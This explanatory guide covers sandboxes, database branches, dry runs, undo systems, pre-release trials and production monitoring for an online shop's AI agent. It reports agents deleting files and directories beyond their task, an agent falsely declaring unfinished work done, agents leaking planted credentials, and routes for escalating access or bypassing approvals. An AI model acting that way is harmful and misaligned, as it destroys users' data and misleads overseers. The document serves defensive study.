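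People approve most of what agents ask for, as described earlier, and this includes requests for more access. The shop can keep these requests rare by giving its agent everything it needs inside the container and in its private copy of staging. It should also record each time a control refuses the agent. If a control refuses the same harmless request every day, such as a request to read a log that the agent needs to diagnose a fault, the limit is too tight, and the shop can add only that permission.

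## Building sandboxes, staging copies and ways to undo

An agent needs few permissions on live systems if it can do most of its work on copies. The online shop therefore has to give its agent copies where mistakes do little harm. These copies have to resemble production closely enough that a change that works on them will also work on the live site.

### Containers, virtual machines, accounts and copies

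| Method | What it isolates | What it costs | How closely it matches production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and processes | Little memory; starts in about a second | Same programs, usually without the data or traffic |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | More memory and a slower start | Same programs, operating system and settings |
| Separate cloud account | Credentials, control plane and bills | A second set of systems to run | Close, if the same scripts build both accounts |
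| Full database copy | Data | As much storage as the original | Same data at the time of copying, but no customers |
| Database branch | Changes made after the branch began | Little storage at first | Same as a full copy |

Containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is safer for running code that nobody has read. Neither limits what an agent with a live password can do to outside systems, so the shop also needs the separate account and the copied data.

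A sandbox is more useful if the agent can return it to an earlier state. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compared their system of the same name with several other ways of doing this.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Files |
| Saving a Docker container and restarting it | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Files |
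| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Files |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Running programs |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Both |

Restoring only the files can cause errors, because a running program's memory may still refer to files that no longer exist. DeltaBox restores files and memory together, and it is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the coding tasks studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the files. This speed matters for an agent that tries hundreds of alternatives. The shop's agent may reset its container only a few times a day, so a copy that takes ten seconds would be fast enough.

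### How a database branch works

A branch is a copy of a database that shares its unchanged data with the original. Most branches use copy-on-write, where the system copies a piece of data only when somebody changes it. Suppose the shop's order database holds 40 GB in 5 million 8 KB pages (blocks of data).

1. The system creates the branch by recording which pages make up the database at that moment. It copies no orders.
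2. When the agent reads an order on the branch, the system fetches the shared page.
3. When the agent first changes a page, the system copies that page and changes the copy. Production still uses the original.
4. When production changes a page, the system keeps the old version for the branch.
5. When the agent discards the branch, the system deletes only the pages that no other branch uses.

If the agent changes 1,000 pages, the branch adds about 8 MB. If it fills in a new column for every order, it may rewrite the whole order table and lose most of the storage saving. Storage can also depend on the product. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that Neon, a hosted database service, needed 43 times more storage under workloads with many schema changes. Neon also gives each branch its own computing power.

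No product is best at everything. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that Neon ran queries on a branch with almost no slowdown, but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes built up. The shop's agent needs only a few branches at a time, so fast queries matter more than fast branching.

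Branches can still compete for the same hardware. In *Git4Data* (2026), 1,000 agents each created a branch at the same time. Creating the branches took very few resources, but the processors and disks the agents shared became the bottleneck. The shop should run its branches on different machines from the live database, or a heavy test could slow the website.

A branch of the order database also doesn't include the shop's search index or its stored invoices. *Chronos* (2026) describes a system that branches several data stores together. Without such a system, the agent could test new orders against an old index.

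### A schema change on a branch

The shop stores each delivery address as one block of text. It wants a separate postcode column that every order must fill in.

1. At 10:00 a script creates branch A from the live database. It gives the agent a password that works only on branches, which have no route to e-mail, payments or the internet.
2. The agent adds an empty `postcode` column to A.
3. It creates branch B from A and fills the column by extracting postcodes from the addresses.
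4. A test script compares B with A. Both have 400,000 orders with the same total value, but 1,250 orders on B have no postcode, so the database refuses to make the column compulsory.
5. The agent finds that those customers collected their orders from the shop. It discards B, creates branch C from A and requires a postcode only for deliveries. The tests pass.
6. The agent submits the commands and the test results. An engineer reviews them, takes a snapshot of the live database and runs the commands there.

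The agent goes back to A because repairing B could leave traces of the failed attempt. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that uses the same approach to sort customers into loyalty tiers.

The engineer promotes the change by running the tested commands on production. Replacing production with branch C would lose the orders taken since the branch was created, which at 30 an hour will be about 60 by noon. Some systems, including Dolt, can merge a branch into the original, which would keep the new orders, but somebody would still have to decide what to do if both versions had changed the same record.

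The branch has no customers, so the test can't show how the change affects them. If filling the column locks the order table for 40 seconds, nobody notices on the branch, but in production every checkout stops for that long. The engineer can avoid this by filling the column in 400 batches of 1,000 orders, which locks a few records at a time.

### Dry runs and plans

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Plan-then-apply tools also save the list of changes so a person can review it before the tool makes them. Terraform, the tool that deleted Grigorev's course site, works this way if the user saves a plan and then applies that file.

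Dry runs vary in how much they check. `kubectl`, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, has one that prints what it would send and another that has the cluster check the request without saving it. AWS's dry run for server commands checks only whether the user has permission. If the shop's agent ran one before deleting a live server, a successful result would mean only that the agent was allowed to delete it.

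Some services offer no way to test an action before taking it. AWS has no dry run for deleting a database, and many smaller services, such as a courier's booking site, have no test version. Where a test version exists, it still can't reproduce outcomes that depend on somebody else, such as whether a bank will approve a payment or how a customer will react to a message. In these cases, the agent can only show a person the exact request before sending it.

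Another AI model's prediction of what a command will do is a poor substitute for running it in a sandbox. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up script that finds its folder through an environment variable. The predicting model assumed the variable had a value, but on the real machine it had none, so the script deleted system programs.

Plans also go out of date. Suppose that at 10:00 the agent lists 3,100 unpaid orders for deletion, and a manager approves the list at 14:00. By then, two of the customers have paid. If the agent deletes everything on the list, it deletes two paid orders. If it instead searches again and deletes every order that is still unpaid, it spares those two but may delete others that the manager never saw.

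The agent should delete only orders that are on the list and still unpaid, inside a database transaction that cancels itself if the number differs from 3,100. Here the agent would find 3,098 orders, cancel the transaction and make a new plan. Terraform similarly rejects a saved plan if its state file has changed since the plan was made, but this check can miss changes made directly in the cloud provider's control panel.

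### Test modes for payments and e-mail

Payment processors such as Stripe give a merchant separate test and live keys. With a test key, the merchant's agent can charge made-up card numbers, issue refunds and trigger declined payments without moving any money. Stripe's secret test keys begin with `sk_test_` and its secret live keys with `sk_live_`, so the staging program can check the prefix at startup and exit if it finds a live key.

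Test mode can't show how a real bank's fraud checks will treat an order, or whether a customer will dispute a charge. After a successful test, an employee could make one small live payment with the shop's own card.

For e-mail, staging can use a mail catcher, a server that stores messages without delivering them. An agent testing the "your order is cancelled" template would see all 40,000 messages arrive there. A mail catcher can't show whether outside providers would treat a message as spam. Invented addresses in staging should end in `example.com`, which internet standards reserve for examples, so that they can't belong to a real person.

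### Systems that let agents undo their work

Few agents can reverse what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability and that even fewer agents could reverse outside effects such as payments.

One experiment suggests that undo makes agents more successful as well as safer. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS records the system's state before each attempt, runs at most 20 commands, then scores the result by its alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the score is worse than before, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS either rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

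| Method | Faults repaired, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) |

These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, on a small set of simulated faults, but the difference is large. Undo helped because each new attempt started from the original fault rather than from the damage left by the last one. The method has limits on a live system. In one of the researchers' examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and real customers would be affected by that temporary increase. STRATUS also assumes that nobody else is changing the system, and its designers accept that it can't perfectly undo every interaction with the outside world.

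Another approach delays the effects of a whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's file changes to a temporary copy and holds its messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks the whole task, then either makes the changes and sends the messages or discards everything. In a test written by its designers, it stopped all 45 harmful tasks, compared with 14 for methods adapted from existing defences. One of the harmful tasks used a clean-up command that stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted too many files. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds.

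Cordon can't recall a message once it has left the outbox. Holding messages back also limits what an agent can do, because the agent can't get a reply to an e-mail that is still in the outbox.

*CoAgent* (2026) builds undo into each tool. Before acting, the tool saves whatever a reversal would need, and it keeps a script that can restore the earlier state. To delete a database, for example, it first saves the structure and every row. It deletes the saved material once the session's work becomes final, so the shop would still need ordinary backups. *CoAgent* labels e-mail and payments unrecoverable and holds them until the agents earlier in its fixed order have finished.

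Simpler systems copy everything, as the prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) did. It copied a 250 MB project before each change and recovered from all 20 failures the researchers caused. Installing a software package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, which is 39% longer, although the paper gives the overhead as 14.5%.

Restoring a copy can also erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested a remedy that compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept a colleague's when the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they overlapped, it left the file for somebody to sort out.

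An agent has to know whether an action happened before it can undo it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a service carries out a request but its confirmation is lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.54% of runs under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in 46.72% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.33% of trials.

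An idempotency key can prevent duplicate payments. This reference number stays the same when an agent repeats a request, so the server recognises the repeat and doesn't charge the customer twice. With these keys, correct recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. Across all twelve tasks, however, duplicates fell only to 45.42%, because just three of the services supported the keys. The shop should find out which of its services do, and tell its agent to check the records of the others before trying again.

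### Deleting 48,000 files through a test copy

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test copy. The developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the number of files.

The project analysed historical data on stock options. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The agent completed ten of eleven tasks without trouble. The last task was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing.

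Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the mirror. The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but by then the script had finished.

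The deletions also damaged the project's `.git` folder, which holds its saved history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

The agent was following the instruction to work on a copy, but part of the copy consisted of junctions to the original files. Junctions save space by sharing files, as copy-on-write does, but they don't make a private copy when a program changes or deletes something. A dry run that listed each file's real location would have revealed the problem. So would a file count, since the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the mirror held. A sandbox that blocked changes outside the mirror's real location would have stopped the script. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Microsoft feature for running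 Linux programs.

### Other connections that make a copy unsafe

Engineers commonly create staging by copying production's settings file, which leaves staging with production's passwords. The team should issue new passwords for every copy.

Copied data can contain live connections too. The order database may store the courier's web address, a customer's request for automatic updates and a queue of e-mails waiting to go out. Programs in a newly started copy may send every queued e-mail again. The shop should start each copy without a network connection, empty the queues and replace the outside addresses before letting the agent in.

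Agents also confuse real folders with temporary ones. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*). In another case that month, Claude deleted a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). Such tests should run on a virtual machine with no access to real folders.

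### How realistic a copy should be

Making a copy safer can make its results less reliable. If the shop had tested its postcode change on invented customers, all of them might have had complete addresses. The test would then have passed, and the change would have failed in production on the 1,250 orders without a postcode. Similarly, an operation that locks the live table for 40 seconds would finish instantly on a copy with 20 orders, so the test would not reveal the long lock.

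A staging copy with real customers' details can leak them, and one with a working connection to the courier can book real deliveries. The shop has to decide separately how realistic to make the data, the volume of traffic and the outside connections. To test a schema change, it needs realistic data and volume but no connection to the courier.

A team can also use branches to keep the agent away from real data. The agent develops the change on a branch where a script has replaced names and streets but kept the blanks, odd characters and duplicate records. A fixed program then runs the change on a second branch with real data and returns only totals to the agent, such as "1,250 orders have no postcode". This takes longer, because the agent can't look at the failed orders and may need an engineer to explain them. The protection is worth the delay for customer records, but probably not for a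 product catalogue that anyone can see on the website.

A sandbox that prevents ordinary work creates a different danger, because people turn it off. A user who posted *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* on OpenAI's forum had given the Codex agent full access because it couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. The agent then deleted files outside the project, and about 240 GB of data disappeared from the user's disk. If the shop's agent can't create a file or install a package in its container, the shop should fix the container before staff start running the agent outside it.

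## Testing whether the limits hold before widening access

Organisations often find out too late that the credentials, network rules and safe copies meant to protect their live systems don't work. GitLab learned that its backups were missing when it needed one, and Anthropic ran security tests without verifying that the environments were isolated. The online shop should therefore try to break its own limits before its agent moves from the sandbox to staging, and again before it moves to production.

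The shop should also write down what each move requires. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, proposes an "assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. The contract lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must produce, the checks it can't bypass, its budget, and arrangements for gradual release, rollback and audit.

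### Checks before each move

The shop could set itself these pass marks:

| Check | Evidence | To enter staging | To enter production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Every password, key and token the agent can obtain, tried on every live system | None works on a live system | Each allows only what the permission table allows |
| Tags | The cloud provider's list of resources, compared with the shop's register | No live system has a sandbox or staging tag, and 95% of all tags are correct | The same, and every live system has a `production` tag |
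| Network | Attempts to connect from staging to each live address | None succeeds | None succeeds from staging, and the agent's production connection reaches only approved systems |
| Deletion | Attempts to delete dummy resources by every route | All fail, and the dummies still exist | The same, with the agent's production login |
| Restore | A timed restore from a backup the agent can't delete | Staging works again within three hours | Orders are back within two hours, with at most one hour's orders missing |

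The inventory of credentials has to include the further access an agent could gain with each one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an agent that can't delete a backup directly might still do so by taking on an administrator's role, editing an access policy, retrieving a stored token or asking a less restricted service to act for it.

An overall percentage of correct tags can hide the worst error. If 198 of the shop's 200 resources have the right tag, the score is 99%, but one of the two mistakes could be a sandbox tag on the live order database, which would remove its protection against deletion.

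The network test needs a control, because a broken script would also show no connections getting through. The shop should run the same script from a web server that is allowed to reach the database and check that the script connects. The list of live addresses should include the e-mail, payment and courier services.

A script, rather than the agent, should attempt the test deletions, since an agent might decline to try and leave the barrier untested. Each dummy system needs the same tags and protection as the real one. Jarmak recommends checking that the ordinary login fails, and that a login with extra rights succeeds at its one intended action but fails at closely related ones. The agent's behaviour needs separate tests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using one sandbox to see whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and another to see whether someone can induce it to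 bypass its controls.

Approval steps can fail in the same way as other barriers. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions until a person decided on them, then found that some scripts ran without it when a component was missing. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, warns that a setting can disable an approval step in production even though the step is in the code. The shop should test the exact version it plans to release by rejecting a proposal and then by disabling the approval service, confirming each time that nothing changes.

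One successful restore shows that a backup can work but gives little evidence of how often it will. On the earlier figures, the live database becomes a bigger risk than the e-mail service if restoration fails more than about 6% of the time. By the formula explained below, the shop needs 49 successful restores in a row to rule out a failure rate that high. It can do these over seven weeks with little extra work by refilling staging each night from the latest backup instead of from the live database.

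### Reading results from the systems

An agent's report is weak evidence of what it did. Jarmak relays a developer's account of an agent that took over a task after an earlier attempt had changed nothing. The agent found a tidy project folder and a nearly complete task list, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the job done, but it hadn't changed anything either.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' safety on 212 programming tasks, each containing a trap. After each run, a script inspects the files, databases and logs instead of relying on the agent's report. In one task, a tool's description tells the agent to attach all its settings to a simple query. The settings include fake passwords, so if one appears in the receiving service's log, the agent has leaked it. The test counts harm even if the agent later repairs it.

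An agent can also avoid harm by being unable to do the job. Each task therefore has a harmless twin that needs the same skills, and a task counts only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. The score is the share of those tasks in which the agent did harm at least once in four runs. Feng and colleagues tested 51 combinations of model and harness in 86,496 runs. Some of the results:

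| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% |

Every combination of model and harness did harm on at least 18.7% of tasks. GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in one harness and 77.0% in another, although it completed 96.2% of the twins in both. Every task contains a trap, and the researchers had turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, so these figures don't show how often agents cause accidents in ordinary use. The agents may also have recognised that they were being tested, which could have raised or lowered the rates.

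One run shows why the script has to check more than the place where the agent was working. An agent suspected that a supplied program was harmful, so it ran the program on copied files in a temporary folder that it called a sandbox. The copies didn't change, and the agent concluded that the program did nothing. But the program could write anywhere on the disk, and it had put ten junk files in the real project.

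The shop should compare its own systems before and after each trial in the same way, using row counts, resource lists, outgoing mail and payment records that the agent can't edit.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

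(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean runs, the agent could therefore still fail 1% of the time. For an agent that makes 50 production changes a day, or 18,250 a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about 180 failures a year.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures a year at that rate |
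|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 4,700 |
| 300 | 1% | 180 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 55,000 | 0.0055% | 1 |

If an agent does 50 runs a day and fails on 1% of them, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% in a day and 97% in a week. Showing that it fails no more than once a year takes about 55,000 clean runs, or three years of work. The shop's earlier estimates of expected loss were based on an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 clean runs to support.

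The upper limit on an agent's failure rate is different from the forecast chance that its next run fails. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that after ten clean runs, the chance of a failure on the eleventh is about 8.3%, assuming every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. They object to trusting an agent after ten approvals because ten runs can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

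The shop learns far more from running 300 different tasks than from running one task 300 times, because repeated runs aren't independent and most give the same result. Across all of Feng and colleagues' combinations, harm appeared in 46.0% of cases with a single run and in 55.0% with four runs. If each run had been independent, with a 46% chance of harm, it would have appeared in 1 − 0.54⁴ ≈ 91% of cases with four runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported failure rate of 0% can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

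Human approval also distorts the count. Taneja and Weber explain that if a reviewer rejects the agent's bad proposals, a clean record partly reflects the reviewer's judgment. The shop should therefore score the agent's original proposals and count each one that was rejected or corrected as a failure.

Each kind of action needs its own record, because hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence of how an agent handles passwords. Taneja and Weber suggest 29 clean runs for editing documents, where they tolerate a 10% failure rate, and 149 for merging code, where they tolerate 2%. They accept no number of clean runs as sufficient for destructive commands and deployments, because a clean record doesn't make those actions reversible.

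### Why success in staging may not carry over

All these calculations assume that the test tasks come from the same mix as the live ones. The stopping rule in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption. Under that rule, testing continues until the estimated chance of a previously unseen failure falls below a chosen threshold.

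Staging rarely has the same mix of cases as production. Suppose an agent corrects addresses on orders, and in 5% of production cases the customer is editing the order at the same moment. If that never happens in staging and the agent gets 20% of those cases wrong, its failure rate in production is at least 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, even if it never fails in staging.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model gap" for the difference between the conditions a test assumes and the real ones. "Model" here means a model of the surroundings, not an AI model. One of the paper's examples is a stand-in for an outside service that doesn't enforce the real service's request limit. An agent that looks up 10,000 postcodes without trouble in staging might be cut off after 100 in production. Testing can narrow the gap but can't prove that it has closed, because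 nobody can list every relevant condition and the conditions keep changing. Low failure rates in developers' system cards have the same weakness when they come from simulations.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend increasing exposure in stages. For address corrections, the shop could do this as follows:

1. Replay last month's corrections on a copy.
2. Give the agent today's requests and record its proposals, while an employee makes the actual changes.
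3. Let the agent make one correction in 50, which is one a day.
4. Raise that share as the results come in.

Only the last two stages show how the agent's changes affect customers. The shop can't rely on evidence from elsewhere, because little exists. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, reviewed 22 systems that use language models to run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

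### What to watch in production

Three signs suggest that an agent has left its limits.

| Sign | Where it shows | Possible harmless cause | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call to an unexpected host | The proxy's log | A software package has a new download site | Block the call |
| An unfamiliar credential | Login records at the target | An engineer has replaced a password | Suspend the agent's access |
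| A request outside the permission table | Refusals by the database or control plane | Somebody worded the task badly | Refuse it, and suspend access if the agent tries another route |

Krentsel and colleagues argue that an alert limits damage only if it triggers a response chosen in advance. They also warn that monitors built on the same assumptions as the limits can miss the same problems. The shop should therefore also watch a few independent figures, such as total refunds and the number of live orders.

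Fake passwords also work as an alarm outside a benchmark. The shop can leave one in the project folder. No legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it means that the agent, or an intruder, is trying credentials it has found, as PocketOS's agent did. An alarm can't replace a barrier, though, because that agent's deletion took nine seconds.

### Stopping without doing more harm

When an agent goes outside its limits, software outside the agent should cancel its credentials and refuse it new ones. An engineer should then look for commands that are still running, because a database may keep running a command after the session that sent it has ended. The shop should save the logs and the agent's workspace before anyone cleans up, and check the systems directly for damage. A person should decide whether the agent may resume.

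Stopping can itself break a live system. Suppose a migration moves postcodes from the shop's address text into the new column, in 400 batches of 1,000 orders, and deletes them from the old text as it goes. If it stops after batch 150, the old version of the website can't find the postcodes for 150,000 orders, and the new version can't find them for the other 250,000.

The shop can avoid this by filling the new column first, then switching the website to it, and removing the old text only later. The website will then keep working even if the migration stops partway. A fixed program with its own credential should run the batches. Suspending the agent then won't interrupt them, and an engineer can choose whether to finish or reverse the job. If the migration is destroying data, the engineer should stop it immediately.

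Without idempotency keys, a stopped agent may also repeat a refund when it restarts. Jarmak recommends testing for this by killing the process at set points around each external action and discarding any trial in which the kill came at the wrong moment. The recovery steps need testing too, because attempted recovery can itself cause severe damage, as it did in the cloud failures described in research Jarmak cites.

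### When to narrow access again

Test results apply only to the combination of model and harness that the shop tested. *HarnessSafe* (2026) calls this pairing the smallest unit about which one can make a meaningful safety claim, and GLM-5.3's results in different harnesses support that view. Changing the agent's standing instructions can also affect the results.

| Event | Access until the agent passes again | What to repeat |
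|---|---|---|
| New model or harness | Proposals only in production | All trials, then the staged release |
| New tool | Existing access, without the tool | Credential, network and deletion checks |
| Changed credential or role | No access through that credential | Credential and deletion checks |
| Near miss | Approval for that kind of action | Trials of that action, once engineers have fixed the cause |

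The supplier of an online model may update it without the shop doing anything. The shop should request a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and otherwise run a short set of trials every day.

Any forbidden action that a control blocks is a near miss, and it counts as a failure by the agent even though it did no harm. One failure in 300 runs raises the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate to about 1.6%, from 1% with no failures.

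The shop also shouldn't keep restarting the count until the agent passes. Suppose the pass mark is 59 clean runs in a row, which is meant to rule out a failure rate of 5%. With unlimited restarts, an agent that fails 5% of the time will still pass eventually, after 392 runs on average by Taneja and Weber's formula. The shop should find and fix the cause of each failure before starting a new count, and keep a record of the failed attempts.
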